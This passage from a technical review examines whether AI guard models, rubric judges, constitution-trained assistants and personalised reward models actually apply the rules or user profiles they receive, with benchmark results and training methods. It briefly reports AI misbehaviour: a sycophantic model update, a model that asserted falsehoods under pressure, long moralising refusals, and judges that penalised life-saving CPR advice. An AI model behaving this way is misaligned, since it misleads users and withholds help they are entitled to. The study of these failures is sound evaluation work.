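Other guards also scored close to 0.5 on the crossed test, as expected for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which apply fixed categories and did not receive the rules. The classifiers that Sadhu and colleagues trained on the crossed test itself, using the activations of general models, are a more informative comparison. The best, on Qwen3-8B, reached an AUROC of 0.670 and got 11% of sets completely right, so the activations contained some information about how the rule applied to the case, but not enough for a usable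 guard.

### Why public benchmarks miss the fault

Sadhu and colleagues judged that four of seven public compliance benchmarks could not show whether a detector uses the rules. A word-counting classifier could predict DynaBench's answers from the conversations alone and SafePyramid's from the rules alone.

The other two were OmniCompliance and AIReg-Bench. Each case in OmniCompliance included a statement of the outcome, such as a fine of €725,000 for privacy violations. Deleting these statements only lowered the average AUROC of the researchers' own detector from 0.968 to 0.952, since the rest of the text still revealed the answer. This can happen when writers decide that a case will be a violation before they write it, because the decision affects their choice of words. AIReg-Bench has expert labels, but a word-counting classifier still reached 0.957 from the documents alone.

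On DynaBench, LPG scored 0.681 with the correct rules, 0.687 with rules from an unrelated case and 0.913 with no rules. It did better without rules partly because the version that Sadhu and colleagues ran could read only 1,024 tokens, so a long list of rules pushed out parts of the conversation. Still, a benchmark is a poor measure of how well a guard follows rules if the guard scores highest without any.

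In partial defence of DynaBench, the word-counting classifier succeeded only when it had trained on part of the test set. When it trained on DynaBench's separate training set, it did little better than chance. A guard that has never seen the test set may therefore be unable to use this shortcut, although it could still use a general sense of harm as another.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafePyramid* that many of DynaBench's rules concern style, such as never using emojis, so a good score may be weak evidence of how well a guard applies rules on dangerous content. Their own benchmark pairs 1,000 conversations with 3,000 policies, and the guard must identify every rule that the conversation breaks. The first level uses independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, so one rule can cancel another or make it stricter. The third rewrites the policy using an invented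 framework with its own vocabulary, so that the guard cannot rely on familiar ideas of harm. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, found the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

These scores are low partly because each policy contains about 20 rules and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If errors were independent, a model that judged 97% of rules correctly would get the full set right a little over half the time, and one that judged 90% correctly would do so about 12% of the time. GPT-5.5's score may fall at the third level because it had been relying on familiar ideas of harm, or because the invented vocabulary is harder to read. A swap test within each level would help separate these explanations.

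### The same image under different policies

PolicyShiftBench, which Song and colleagues published in July 2026, measures the fault directly. It combines seven kinds of risk, including nudity, violence, drugs and private information, with settings such as family platforms, medical education and journalism to produce 28 policies. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity in an anatomical image, while a family policy blocks it everywhere. The benchmark's 2,000 test items use only 265 images, and for 262 of those images the right answer is to block in some items and allow in others.

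In each item, the model receives one policy for each of the seven risks and must block the image if any policy prohibits it. The paired score, described in the testing section, uses pairs that share an image and a risk. It is the share of correct pairs for each image and risk, averaged over all image-risk combinations. The figures below average the results from the two halves of the benchmark.

| Model | F1 | Paired score |
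|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 51.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4% | 27.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6% | 50.6% |

The first two models are specialised guards. A company choosing by F1 would pick GuardReasoner-VL-3B over GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 handled about 14 times as many policy changes correctly. Larger size helped, but Qwen2.5-VL's paired score rose from 4.8% at 7 billion parameters to only 27.4% at 72 billion.

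### Training on matched pairs

Song and colleagues then trained their own guard, PolicyShiftGuard, from Qwen2.5-VL in two stages. The first was supervised training on 3,000 examples. A program supplied the answers, as it had for the benchmark. The researchers randomised the policies' order and identifying labels so that the model could not learn, for instance, that the third policy was always about drugs.

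The second stage used 3,816 examples built around matched pairs. Both prompts in a pair have the same image, but one has a policy that blocks it and the other a policy that allows it. Besides the usual training loss, the model incurs a pair loss:

L = max(0, m − [s(block | blocking policy) − s(block | permitting policy)])

Here s is the model's score for the answer "block", and m is the margin by which the score under the blocking policy should exceed the score under the permitting one. If m is 1 and the two scores are 3.0 and 2.8, the difference is 0.2 and the loss is 0.8. Once the difference reaches 1, the loss is zero. A context-blind model gives both prompts the same score, so its loss is m whether it blocks or allows the image, and it can lower this loss only by responding to the policy.

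After training, the 7B model's average F1 rose from 20.6% to 76.9%, and its paired score rose from 4.8% to 72.1%. Half of the benchmark uses 12 policies that the researchers kept out of training. The paired score on these rose from 0% to 70.4%, close to the 73.8% on policies used in training. The gap in overall accuracy was larger, with 86.3% on the training policies and 69.9% on the new ones, where people scored 90%. All the policies have a similar format and cover the same seven risks, so the results don't show how the model would handle a long legal document.

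Comparing the stages gives a less tidy account of why the training worked:

- Supervised training in a fixed order already raised the 7B model's paired score on the new policies to 67.2%.
- Randomising the order improved average F1 from 65.7% to 72.9% but lowered that paired score to 57.5%.
- The matched-pair stage brought it back up to 70.4%, while the paired score on familiar policies fell from 83.1% to 73.8%.
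- For the 3B model, the matched-pair stage slightly lowered the paired score on new policies, from 52.2% to 50.5%.

Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary supervised training on answers computed from the policies. The pair loss still mattered in the second stage. When the researchers continued training without it, the 7B model's average F1 fell to 59.2%, well below its score after the first stage. Redundancy may therefore not be the whole problem, because the matched pairs remove it with or without the extra loss. A developer who tries matched pairs should check that each stage helps, and keep the model from the previous stage in case it doesn't.

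Two other projects used similar methods for guards that judge records of agents' actions. In one of them, *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to choose the relevant policy from a library before giving a verdict. They shuffled the policies, changed their identifiers and added decoys. Without these variations, the average F1 over six benchmarks fell only from 88.2% to 87.5%. A version without policy selection still scored 85.8%, which suggests that these benchmarks rarely require a guard to find the right policy.

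*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) changed the permissions or exceptions in a policy while keeping the agent's actions the same, and also changed the actions while keeping the policy the same. Its 8B guard reached 89.5% accuracy on the paper's own test, where DynaGuard-8B scored 64.1%. On DynaBench, DynaGuard-8B scored 80.1% and the *AdaGuard* model scored 76.8%. Each guard did better on the test that matched its own training data, so neither result shows that a guard can follow new policies in general. *AdaGuard* did not test the parts of its method separately, so it is unknown how much the changed policies contributed.

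### Letting the guard reason first

Written reasoning made a large difference on the crossed test. Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.507 when Sadhu and colleagues made it answer in a single token, and 0.849 when they let it reason first. With reasoning, it got 74.4% of sets completely right, which is evidence that the test is solvable.

The researchers ran the reasoning version on only 40 of the 200 sets, with one prompt and one random seed. The reported percentages match 29 correct sets out of 39, so one set probably gave no usable result. The 95% interval runs from 59% to 85%. The reasoning version also used far more computation, and they did not give the single-token version a comparable amount in any other form. The result doesn't show that reasoning is the only way to solve these sets, or that it would work as well on vaguer rules with no numbers to compare.

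LPG's ten latent tokens were meant to capture much of this benefit. On the altered DynaBench, LPG came within a point of a version that wrote out its reasoning, but on the crossed test it scored close to chance. Shortening the reasoning may therefore have stopped the model from comparing the rule with the case, without lowering its DynaBench score much.

Results on PolicyShiftBench are mixed on whether reasoning helps. Among models with no special training, reasoning raised the paired score of Qwen3.5-4B from 4.4% to 17.8% and that of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 18.6% to 29.8%. But when Song and colleagues trained their 7B guard to reason before answering, its paired score on new policies was 41.4% after the first stage of training, compared with 57.5% when they trained it to answer directly. Reasoning seems to help a model that has not learned to connect policies to verdicts, but training on the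 verdict itself can work better if suitable examples exist. The tasks also differ, since most decisions in PolicyShiftBench depend on whether an image contains certain things, while those in the crossed test require several steps.

Reasoning also increased Qwen3.5-4B's time per image from 0.09 to 20 seconds, whereas PolicyShiftGuard-7B took 0.16 seconds. A 20-second delay would be unacceptable in a live chat but might be fine for a weekly compliance audit. A company could use a fast guard for most traffic and a reasoning model for cases under rules that depart from ordinary ideas of harm.

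### Judges that use rubrics

Developers also use language models to grade answers against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. These judges could ignore the rubric in much the same way, by grading answers on their general quality.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram et al., 2026) tested whether a judge model follows its written criteria, using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. Mistral-7B reversed the meaning of one criterion in each of 1,000 conversations, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then judged the same answer under both versions. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases when Gemma had written the answers and 32.2% when Llama had.

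These rates are low, but 100% may not be the right target. Suppose the original criterion is that the answer recommends seeing a doctor, and the reversed one is that it advises against seeing a doctor. An answer that never mentions doctors fails both, so the verdict should stay the same. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and reversed the answer instead, the judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. This suggests that the judge was weak in general or that some of the generated pairs were faulty. The experiment is a reason to be cautious about small judges, but it doesn't establish that stronger ones ignore rubrics.

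*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a simpler change. The researchers reversed the scoring scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and left the descriptions of quality as they were. If a judge follows the rubric, subtracting its new score from 6 should give its old one. Because a judge's scores sometimes vary between runs, the researchers also ran the original rubric twice and used the agreement between those runs as a baseline.

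On 1,600 article summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when the rubric stayed the same and 80.8% when the scale was reversed, a drop of 16.9 points. GPT-5.4's agreement after the reversal was similar, at 81.9%, but it fell by only 4.2 points because its baseline was 86.2%. Without the baselines, the two judges would have looked equally reliable. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the drop exceeded two points in 30 of the 35 combinations.

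The judges mostly followed the reversed scale, though the usual meaning of the numbers still had some influence on their scores. A judge that ignored the reversal completely would match its old score only when it gave a 3. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each answer in both directions and averaging the results, which takes one extra run and makes the grade less dependent on the direction of the scale.

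*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares several possible causes of a checklist judge's strictness, including the judge model and the rule for combining scores, and finds that the rubric's content matters most. This is compatible with the failures above, because a demanding rubric can lower the scores of all answers without making the judge better at telling which answers meet it. To test whether a judge applies a particular criterion, a developer should therefore change only that criterion and use answers that clearly satisfy one version and fail the other.

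## Assistants trained on a constitution

A constitution is harder to test than a guard model's rules, because the assistant usually answers users without the document in its prompt. The document can then influence answers only through the model's weights, which were trained on examples that people or other models produced while consulting it. Some developers call such a document a model specification. OpenAI's Model Spec had about 28,000 words in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025).

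### How the text enters training

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Constitutional AI method in 2022. In its first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticises the answer using a principle drawn at random from the constitution, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers, without the principle or the critique.

The choice of principle may make no difference to the rewrite. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model's first answer explains how. A principle against illegal advice and a principle against harm would both lead to much the same refusal. If x is the request with its first answer, c is the principle and y is the rewrite, then the conditional mutual information I(y;c|x) is close to zero, even if the model processed each principle fully. A model trained on such examples learns to avoid harm in general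 but learns very little about either principle.

In the next stage, a feedback model reads a request, two answers and a principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices train a preference model, which provides the reward for reinforcement learning. The feedback model might ignore the principle and pick the answer that is better in general. Suppose a developer writes two opposite versions of a principle, and they favour different answers in only 40 of 1,000 pairs. A feedback model that ignores the principle but makes no other mistakes would be wrong in an average of 20 pairs per version, so its labels would be 98% accurate while containing no information about the principle.

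This worry is realistic because the small rubric judges in the previous section often kept their verdict when a criterion was reversed. But judges can also take the wording too literally. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined a Model Spec clause on imminent danger that calls for a disclaimer and generic advice. Judge models marked answers as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this could have saved someone's life.

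According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI uses its specification in two ways. People who label preference data follow it as a rule book, and reasoning models learn to reason about it before they answer, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. For this training, a model writes reasoning and answers with the specification in its prompt, and the developers remove the specification before training on that output. This connects answers to particular clauses more directly than preference labels do. However, a model can settle on an answer first and then cite a clause that fits it, much as LPG usually named the right rule without applying it.

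Other parts of training can also outweigh the constitution. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification. Ahmed and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted its feedback signals.

### Knowledge, compliance and influence

A tester can check three separate things about a model trained on a constitution: whether it can accurately describe what the constitution says, whether it behaves as the constitution requires, and whether it would behave differently if the developer had used a different text.

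Compliance scores measure whether a model's behaviour matches its constitution, but not whether the constitution caused that behaviour. If a constitution forbids help with malware, a model that refuses such requests complies, but it might have learned to refuse from ordinary preference data. A clause can also affect a model that never complies with it, as when the clause requires one-sentence refusals and training shortens them from five sentences to three.

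A model's opinion of its constitution may not match its behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model endorsed its constitution slightly more than Mythos 5 did. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed system prompts to assert falsehoods it judged fairly harmless.

### What developers report about their own models

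*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test, which has 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scores each reply from 1 to 7 using the specification, the conversation and a short rubric. It scores each reply five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

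The Model Spec changed after OpenAI trained the older models, which probably explains part of the improvement. Guo and Wolfe also warn against reading much into the absolute scores, since most of the prompts are simple and they aren't weighted by importance. A more basic limit is that they tested only OpenAI's models. Without a score from a model that never trained on the Model Spec, it's impossible to say how much of the 89% is due to training on it.

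Anthropic's audit partly addresses this by focusing on 40 areas where its constitution departs from generic good behaviour. One of the audit's 15 scores covers whether a model treats caution as having downsides. *Constitutional Adherence* summarises results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), in which Claude Mythos Preview beat three earlier Claude models on eight of the scores and was statistically level with the next best on the other seven. Improvement in these areas is better evidence of the constitution's influence than improvement on clauses that every developer would include, though a more capable model might improve in these areas for other reasons.

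### Comparing models on each other's specifications

Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers on three published sets of rules, with 20 prompts for each statement. When a developer's own model judged its replies, Anthropic scored 82% on its constitution, OpenAI 76% on the Model Spec and Google 64%. Google's rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, so its score may be weak evidence of how Google trains Gemini.

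OpenAI's Model Spec has a clause calling for refusals of about one sentence, with no preaching. GPT models followed this clause well, while Claude models often wrote long refusals with comments that could seem judgemental, even though they followed the Model Spec better overall. This difference suggests that the clause may have shaped OpenAI's models, but OpenAI may also have written it to describe a style its models already had.

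In a broader comparison, *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including the Model Spec, Claude's constitution and several financial regulations. Three judge models selected the obligations that an assistant could obey or break in a single response or tool call. The researchers then excluded those that could only be tested by asking for prohibited content. For each of the 397 obligations in the final test, they generated four probes: a direct request, a scenario, a boundary case and an adversarial request. Every model received the same probes, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the replies.

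Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 59.2% of the rules at every pressure level, Claude Sonnet 4.5 57.7%, GPT-4o 28.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 15.6%. This measure is strict because a rule counts as followed only if the model passes all four probes. GPT-4o's overall score was 21 points lower on the adversarial probes than on the direct ones, while both Claude models scored slightly higher on the adversarial probes.

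The comparison of specifications comes closer to measuring influence. The table shows compliance scores out of 100, which give more weight to rules that use words such as "must" than to rules that use "should". The last three models have no connection to either document.

| Model | Model Spec | Claude's constitution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 | 94 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 92 | 12.1 |
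| GPT-4o | 67 | 79 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 | 71 | 8.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66 | 75 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 78 | 12.3 |

Every model scored higher on Claude's constitution, so its rules were probably easier to follow. The unrelated models scored 9.6 points higher on it on average. After subtracting this difference, Haiku scored 3.8 points higher on its own developer's document, Sonnet 2.5 points higher, and GPT-4o 2.7 points lower. All three confidence intervals include zero.

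The documents may still have had some influence. Haiku's interval runs from −1.6 to 9.1 points, so a sizeable advantage remains possible. The two documents also share many requirements, and training on either could improve compliance with both. The GPT-4o version was 16 months older than the Model Spec in the test, so it could not have trained on that text. GPT-5.5, released four months after the document, did better on a matched set of probes but still broke 31.7% of the strict Model Spec rules, compared with 22.0% and 23.2% for the two Claude models.

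The absolute scores are less reliable than the ranking. Replacing the judge changed one model's score by as much as 22 points but barely changed the ranking. Extraction also sometimes dropped an exception from a rule, so a model that correctly applied the exception could count as breaking the rule.

### When the text does not settle the answer

A model can fail to follow its constitution because the constitution itself is flawed. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* by generating over 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user about to address the board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers scored the answers of twelve models from 0 to 6 by how strongly they favoured each value.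 More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five failed on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of requests where the models disagreed strongly with each other. If five quite different answers all fail, the specification may contradict itself, so that no answer could satisfy it. The researchers found examples of this when they read the cases.

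The three judge models also disagreed, often because they interpreted a principle differently. Each pair gave the same verdict about 70% of the time. If feedback models disagree this way during training, an ambiguous clause produces inconsistent labels, and the assistant is more likely to act on its existing preferences. A test of whether a clause matters should therefore begin with one that judges interpret the same way.

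### Habits from elsewhere in the training data

Even when a clause is clear, accidental patterns in the rest of the training data also shape the model's behavior. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?" It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When asked "Is 2+5=7?", the model wrongly said no in all 20 attempts, but it never did so when asked "2+5=7?", a difference its constitution hardly explains.

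Researchers looked for the cause of such habits in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. About 250 training examples taught it to correct questions that credit someone with another person's invention, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model also learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples, or adding correct answers about real inventors, reduced this error, and the trained models still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

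Murray and colleagues also built an automated search for prompts that trigger a behaviour in situations where it is inappropriate. Of the 75 prompts it produced for each model and behaviour, 52% made Haiku 4.5 contradict the user without good reason, compared with 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The search selects for failures, so these rates don't represent ordinary use.

When the researchers added Anthropic's published system prompts, failures in the Claude models became much rarer and harder to reproduce, but did not disappear. The detailed instructions may have helped, but so may the extra text. In a separate experiment, the researchers put example conversations before Tülu 3's invention questions. All the examples reduced the false rejections, including unrelated conversations and even ten of the training examples that had taught the model to reject claims. Testing whether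 the content of Anthropic's instructions helped would therefore require a placebo prompt of the same length.

### Editing the constitution

To measure a clause's influence directly, a developer needs two versions of it that call for different behaviour. For example, one version of the clause on refusals could require a single sentence and the other a paragraph of explanation. The developer would train one model on each version, keeping the starting point, the requests and the rest of the document the same, and compare their refusals on new requests. The refusals should differ in length, but both models should refuse the same requests. Training another pair on identical text with different random seeds would show how much two models differ by chance.

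A first step that takes less compute than retraining is to give the feedback model both versions of the constitution with the same pairs of answers and count how often its choice changes. If it never changes, reinforcement learning on those labels cannot teach the clause. Even if it does change, later training could still remove the effect, so this test doesn't replace retraining. Putting the edited text in a finished assistant's prompt is even easier, but it only tests how the assistant responds to a prompt.

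Outsiders can rarely retrain a commercial model. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes between evidence from a model's behaviour and evidence about the developer's process, and finds significant gaps in the available evidence. A published reversal rate for the feedback model would be process evidence, and would be more informative about the constitution's influence than another compliance score.

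Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic compared detailed constitutions with a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the model with the single principle was quite well aligned and detected harmfulness better than a model trained on human feedback. A long list of principles may therefore add little to general harmlessness, although Kundu and colleagues concluded that detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

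*C3AI* (2025) compares a model trained on 58 of Anthropic's principles with one trained on only 15 of those. Another language model, judging each model's answers against a baseline model's, chose the 58-principle model 45.5% of the time and the 15-principle model 45.9% across all the principles. On principles about how an AI represents itself, the figures were 31.3% and 32.0%. Training clearly changed the answers, since no change would give about 50%, but leaving out 43 principles made almost no difference. But the researchers chose the 15 as a compact version of the full set, so similar results were likely even if both models had learned from the text. Comparing models trained on opposite principles would be a much stronger test.

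OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested opposite content, though not in the form of a constitution. Researchers trained a model on either "aligned" or "misaligned" documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The misaligned documents lowered the model's scores on tests that resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the two kinds of document led to similar scores. These are early results for one model, but they suggest that the effects of text introduced at this stage may not last through later training.

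Experiments that change only the prompt have found that a constitution has a larger effect under adversarial pressure. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), adding a 128-line constitution raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with people's safety judgements from 83.6% to 86.4% in normal conditions and from 33.6% to 69.4% under adversarial prompts. Part of the gain may come from the wording of the task, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question about whether an action was desirable. Even so, testing only in normal conditions would have shown a gain of less than three points, so tests of an edited clause should include adversarial requests.

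## User profiles and learned preference variables

Developers often train an assistant with a reward model, which scores each answer by how much people would like it. Most reward models give an answer the same score no matter who is asking. If 60% of users want short answers and 40% want detailed ones, such a model can favour only one group, and the other gets answers it likes less. A reward model that received a profile of each user could serve both groups if it used the profile.

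### Inferring a profile from past choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, proposed a method that needs no written description of the user. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) has two parts:

- The encoder reads several comparisons that one person has made, each consisting of a request, two answers and the person's choice. It outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in a hidden vector z, which serves as the profile.
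- The decoder is the reward model. It receives a value of z drawn from that distribution and gives each new answer a score r that depends on both the answer and z.

The probability that the person prefers answer A to answer B is

p(A over B | z) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A,z) − r(B,z)])

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

In the notation of the earlier sections, x is now a request with two answers, c is the person's past choices and y is the new choice. Training maximises the average of

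ln p(y|x,z) − β × KL(q(z|c) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the fit, which is higher when the model predicts choices well. The second term penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's distribution, q(z|c), and the prior, p(z), with weight β. The prior is typically a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. In one dimension the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is 0.5 nats when the encoder's mean μ and variance σ² are both 1, and zero only when the encoder's distribution matches the prior. The penalty is meant to stop the encoder from memorising individuals.

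Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on invented users. In a dataset called Pets, both types of user like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs. UltraFeedback-P uses a public collection of answers that GPT-4 had scored for several qualities. Each user is assigned one quality and always chooses the answer that scores higher on it. In the two-type version, the qualities are helpfulness and honesty. The four-type version adds instruction following and truthfulness.

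The researchers removed the pairs of answers on which all types agreed. With two types, a model that can't tell users apart can then only guess. An ordinary reward model built on GPT-2 scored 49.8%, and VPL scored 74.8%. With four types, the scores were 53.5% and 61.5%. The researchers also reversed some of the past choices that VPL received. VPL still beat the ordinary model when they reversed a quarter of the choices, but fell to the ordinary model's level when they reversed half, which left no information about the user. This is good evidence that VPL was using the profile. However, the researchers had set β to zero for UltraFeedback-P, so these runs did not test the penalty.

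### How the profile can become empty

Early in training, z is mostly noise. The decoder also receives the request and both answers, which may be enough to predict most choices without z. Once the decoder ignores z, changing the encoder no longer affects the fit. The encoder can then improve the objective only by reducing the penalty, and it removes the penalty entirely by setting μ to 0 and σ² to 1 for every user. After that, z is pure noise, so using it would not improve the decoder's predictions. This is posterior collapse, the same failure that Bowman and colleagues found in models of sentences.

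A collapsed model can also be the best possible solution if β is large enough. Suppose two equally common types of user disagree on one comparison in ten. Knowing the type can lower the loss by at most 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07 nats per comparison. The average divergence is at least as large as the information z carries about the user, which is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, when z fully identifies the type. Using z can therefore improve the objective only if β is below 0.1. With a larger β, even perfect training would produce a context-blind model.

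### Testing for an empty profile

Kim and Kim trained VPL on two newer models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and looked for collapse in three ways.

The first was the reversal test from the opening section, in which the larger model's encoder gave users and their opposites the same profile on Pets. The smaller model's encoder changed μ to roughly −μ and left the variance unchanged. Yet VPL on the larger model scored 75.3% on Pets in the main comparison, against 60.7% for an ordinary reward model, so the runs behind that score had probably not collapsed completely.

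The reversal test examines the encoder. To examine the decoder, Kim and Kim replaced the encoder's z with a random draw from the prior and measured how much the probability of the user's actual choice changed. In a collapsed model, the change stayed close to zero throughout training, while the encoder's output differed between users at first and then drifted to the prior.

The third measure was the share of active units. A unit is one dimension of z, and it counts as active if the variance of its mean across users is above a threshold, here 0.005. If none of the 1,024 dimensions is active, the encoder is giving every user practically the same profile. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with β = 0.000003. The last row shows Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), Kim and Kim's fix.

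| Model | Two types: accuracy | Two types: active units | Four types: accuracy | Four types: active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 62.59% | – | 57.40% | – |
| VPL | 62.66% | 91% | 57.14% | 0% |
| SPL | 63.71% | 97% | 62.21% | 96% |

On the four-type data, VPL had no active units with either language model at any of the three penalty weights that Kim and Kim tried. It was no more accurate than a model with no user variable.

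A large share of active units is weak evidence that a model uses the profile, although having none is good evidence of collapse. In the two-type results, 91% of VPL's units were active, yet it gained nothing over the ordinary model. The encoder gave different users different profiles, but either the differences were not useful or the decoder did not use them. In another experiment, on the four-type data, users supplied only two to four comparisons. There, 31% of VPL's units were active, and its accuracy was 56.92%, compared with 56.94% for the ordinary model.

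The profile could also improve predictions less here than in the original experiments. An ordinary model scored 62.59% on the two-type data, well above the 49.8% that Poddar and colleagues reported, so Kim and Kim's version probably keeps many pairs on which both types agree. Knowing the user can't improve predictions for those pairs. This may be why even SPL gained only 1.1 points, or about 68 of the 6,042 test cases.

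The penalty is probably not the main reason for these collapses. Its weight, β, ranged from 0.0000003 to 0.00003, and even at the largest weight, the penalty for a profile carrying 0.69 nats could be only about 0.00002 nats. On the two-type data, both language models had no active units at the smallest weight but about 90% active at the middle one. If the penalty were the whole cause, the smallest weight should have kept the most units active. Kim and Kim also suggest that choices between long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so the encoder may never produce a signal that the decoder can learn from. A developer whose model has collapsed can try lowering β, but that may not be enough.

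### Repairing the encoder

SPL has three parts. The first is a loss that rewards the encoder for the mirrored means seen in the working model. If μ′ is the mean for the reversed user, and ℓ and ℓ′ are the logarithms of the two variances, the loss is

L = ½[1 + cos(μ, μ′)] + ½η[1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)]

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and η, usually 0.1, is the weight of the variance part. The first part of the loss is 1 if the encoder gives both users the same non-zero mean, and 0 if the means point in opposite directions. SPL's loss resembles the pair loss in PolicyShiftGuard, which penalised a guard for giving an image the same score under opposite policies, but it applies to the profile rather than the final prediction. The cosine also does not depend on length, so means of 0.001 and −0.001 make the first part zero just as 1 and −1 do, even if the decoder does not use them.

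The second part is a flow, here two learned steps that turn the encoder's normal distribution into a more complicated one. Each step multiplies the current vector by a scale and adds a shift. In an ordinary flow, the scale and shift both depend on an extra vector v from the encoder. SPL also calculates v′, the corresponding vector for the reversed user, and splits v into two parts that add up to v. The shift depends on (v − v′)/2, which changes sign when the choices are reversed, and the scale depends on (v + v′)/2, which does not. If one number in v is 5 for the real user and 1 for the reversed user, the two parts are 2 and 3, and they become −2 and 3 after a reversal.

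The third part changes the decoder so that it uses z to rescale and shift every number in the answer's embedding, instead of receiving z alongside the answer. A clear profile can then affect the score much more than an uncertain one.

Kim and Kim tested the parts separately on the four-type data with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Parts included | Accuracy | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored-means loss | 57.18% | 0% |
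| New decoder | 56.95% | 0% |
| Mirrored-means loss and new decoder | 56.87% | 0% |
| Flow | 59.10% | 11% |
| Flow and mirrored-means loss | 62.14% | 94% |
| Flow and new decoder | 62.08% | 93% |
| All three | 62.21% | 96% |

Every version without the flow collapsed, although on the smaller model the mirrored-means loss alone did activate 46% of units and raised accuracy by only half a point. With the flow, adding either of the other parts gave nearly the full improvement, so the loss was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. Much of the benefit came from having any flow, since replacing SPL's split flow with an ordinary one still gave 60.56%.

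The new decoder mattered more when the data were noisy. With a quarter of the preferences reversed, SPL on the smaller model scored 61.41%. Without the new decoder it scored 58.08%, although 80% of its units were still active. SPL's advantage over an ordinary reward model fell from about 4.5 points to 1.2 when each user supplied only two to four comparisons. SPL used almost no more computation than VPL, at 23.9 GPU hours compared with 23.8.

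Collapse has also appeared in a system that keeps each user's data on their own device. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to each device having so few comparisons that the penalty for departing from the prior outweighs the fit to the data. The main remedies are to replace the standard prior with a mixture of other users' distributions and to pull the profiles of different groups towards separate points. The method also limits the variance so that the encoder can't match the prior just by adding noise.

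With Qwen-2 0.5B, the language model's own scores for the two answers were so informative that the decoder could rely on them, and z received little training signal. As one remedy, Koo and colleagues hid those scores at random half the time, much as Bowman and colleagues had hidden some of the preceding words.

Their decoder has a different weakness, however. As they write the formula, z adds fixed amounts to the scores for "first answer" and "second answer", whatever those answers contain. If the answers come in random order, these amounts can't express a preference for, say, helpful answers over harmless ones. A developer should check that z can interact with the content of the answers before looking for more complicated causes of collapse.

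### What invented users leave untested

An invented user who always picks the more honest answer is much easier to identify than a real person, who may want honesty about medical results and encouragement about a first novel. Real people also change their minds, and their differences may not fit into two or four types. Reversing a quarter of the choices at random simulates carelessness but none of these complications. Poddar and colleagues had to invent users because no large dataset recorded realistic disagreements between many people.

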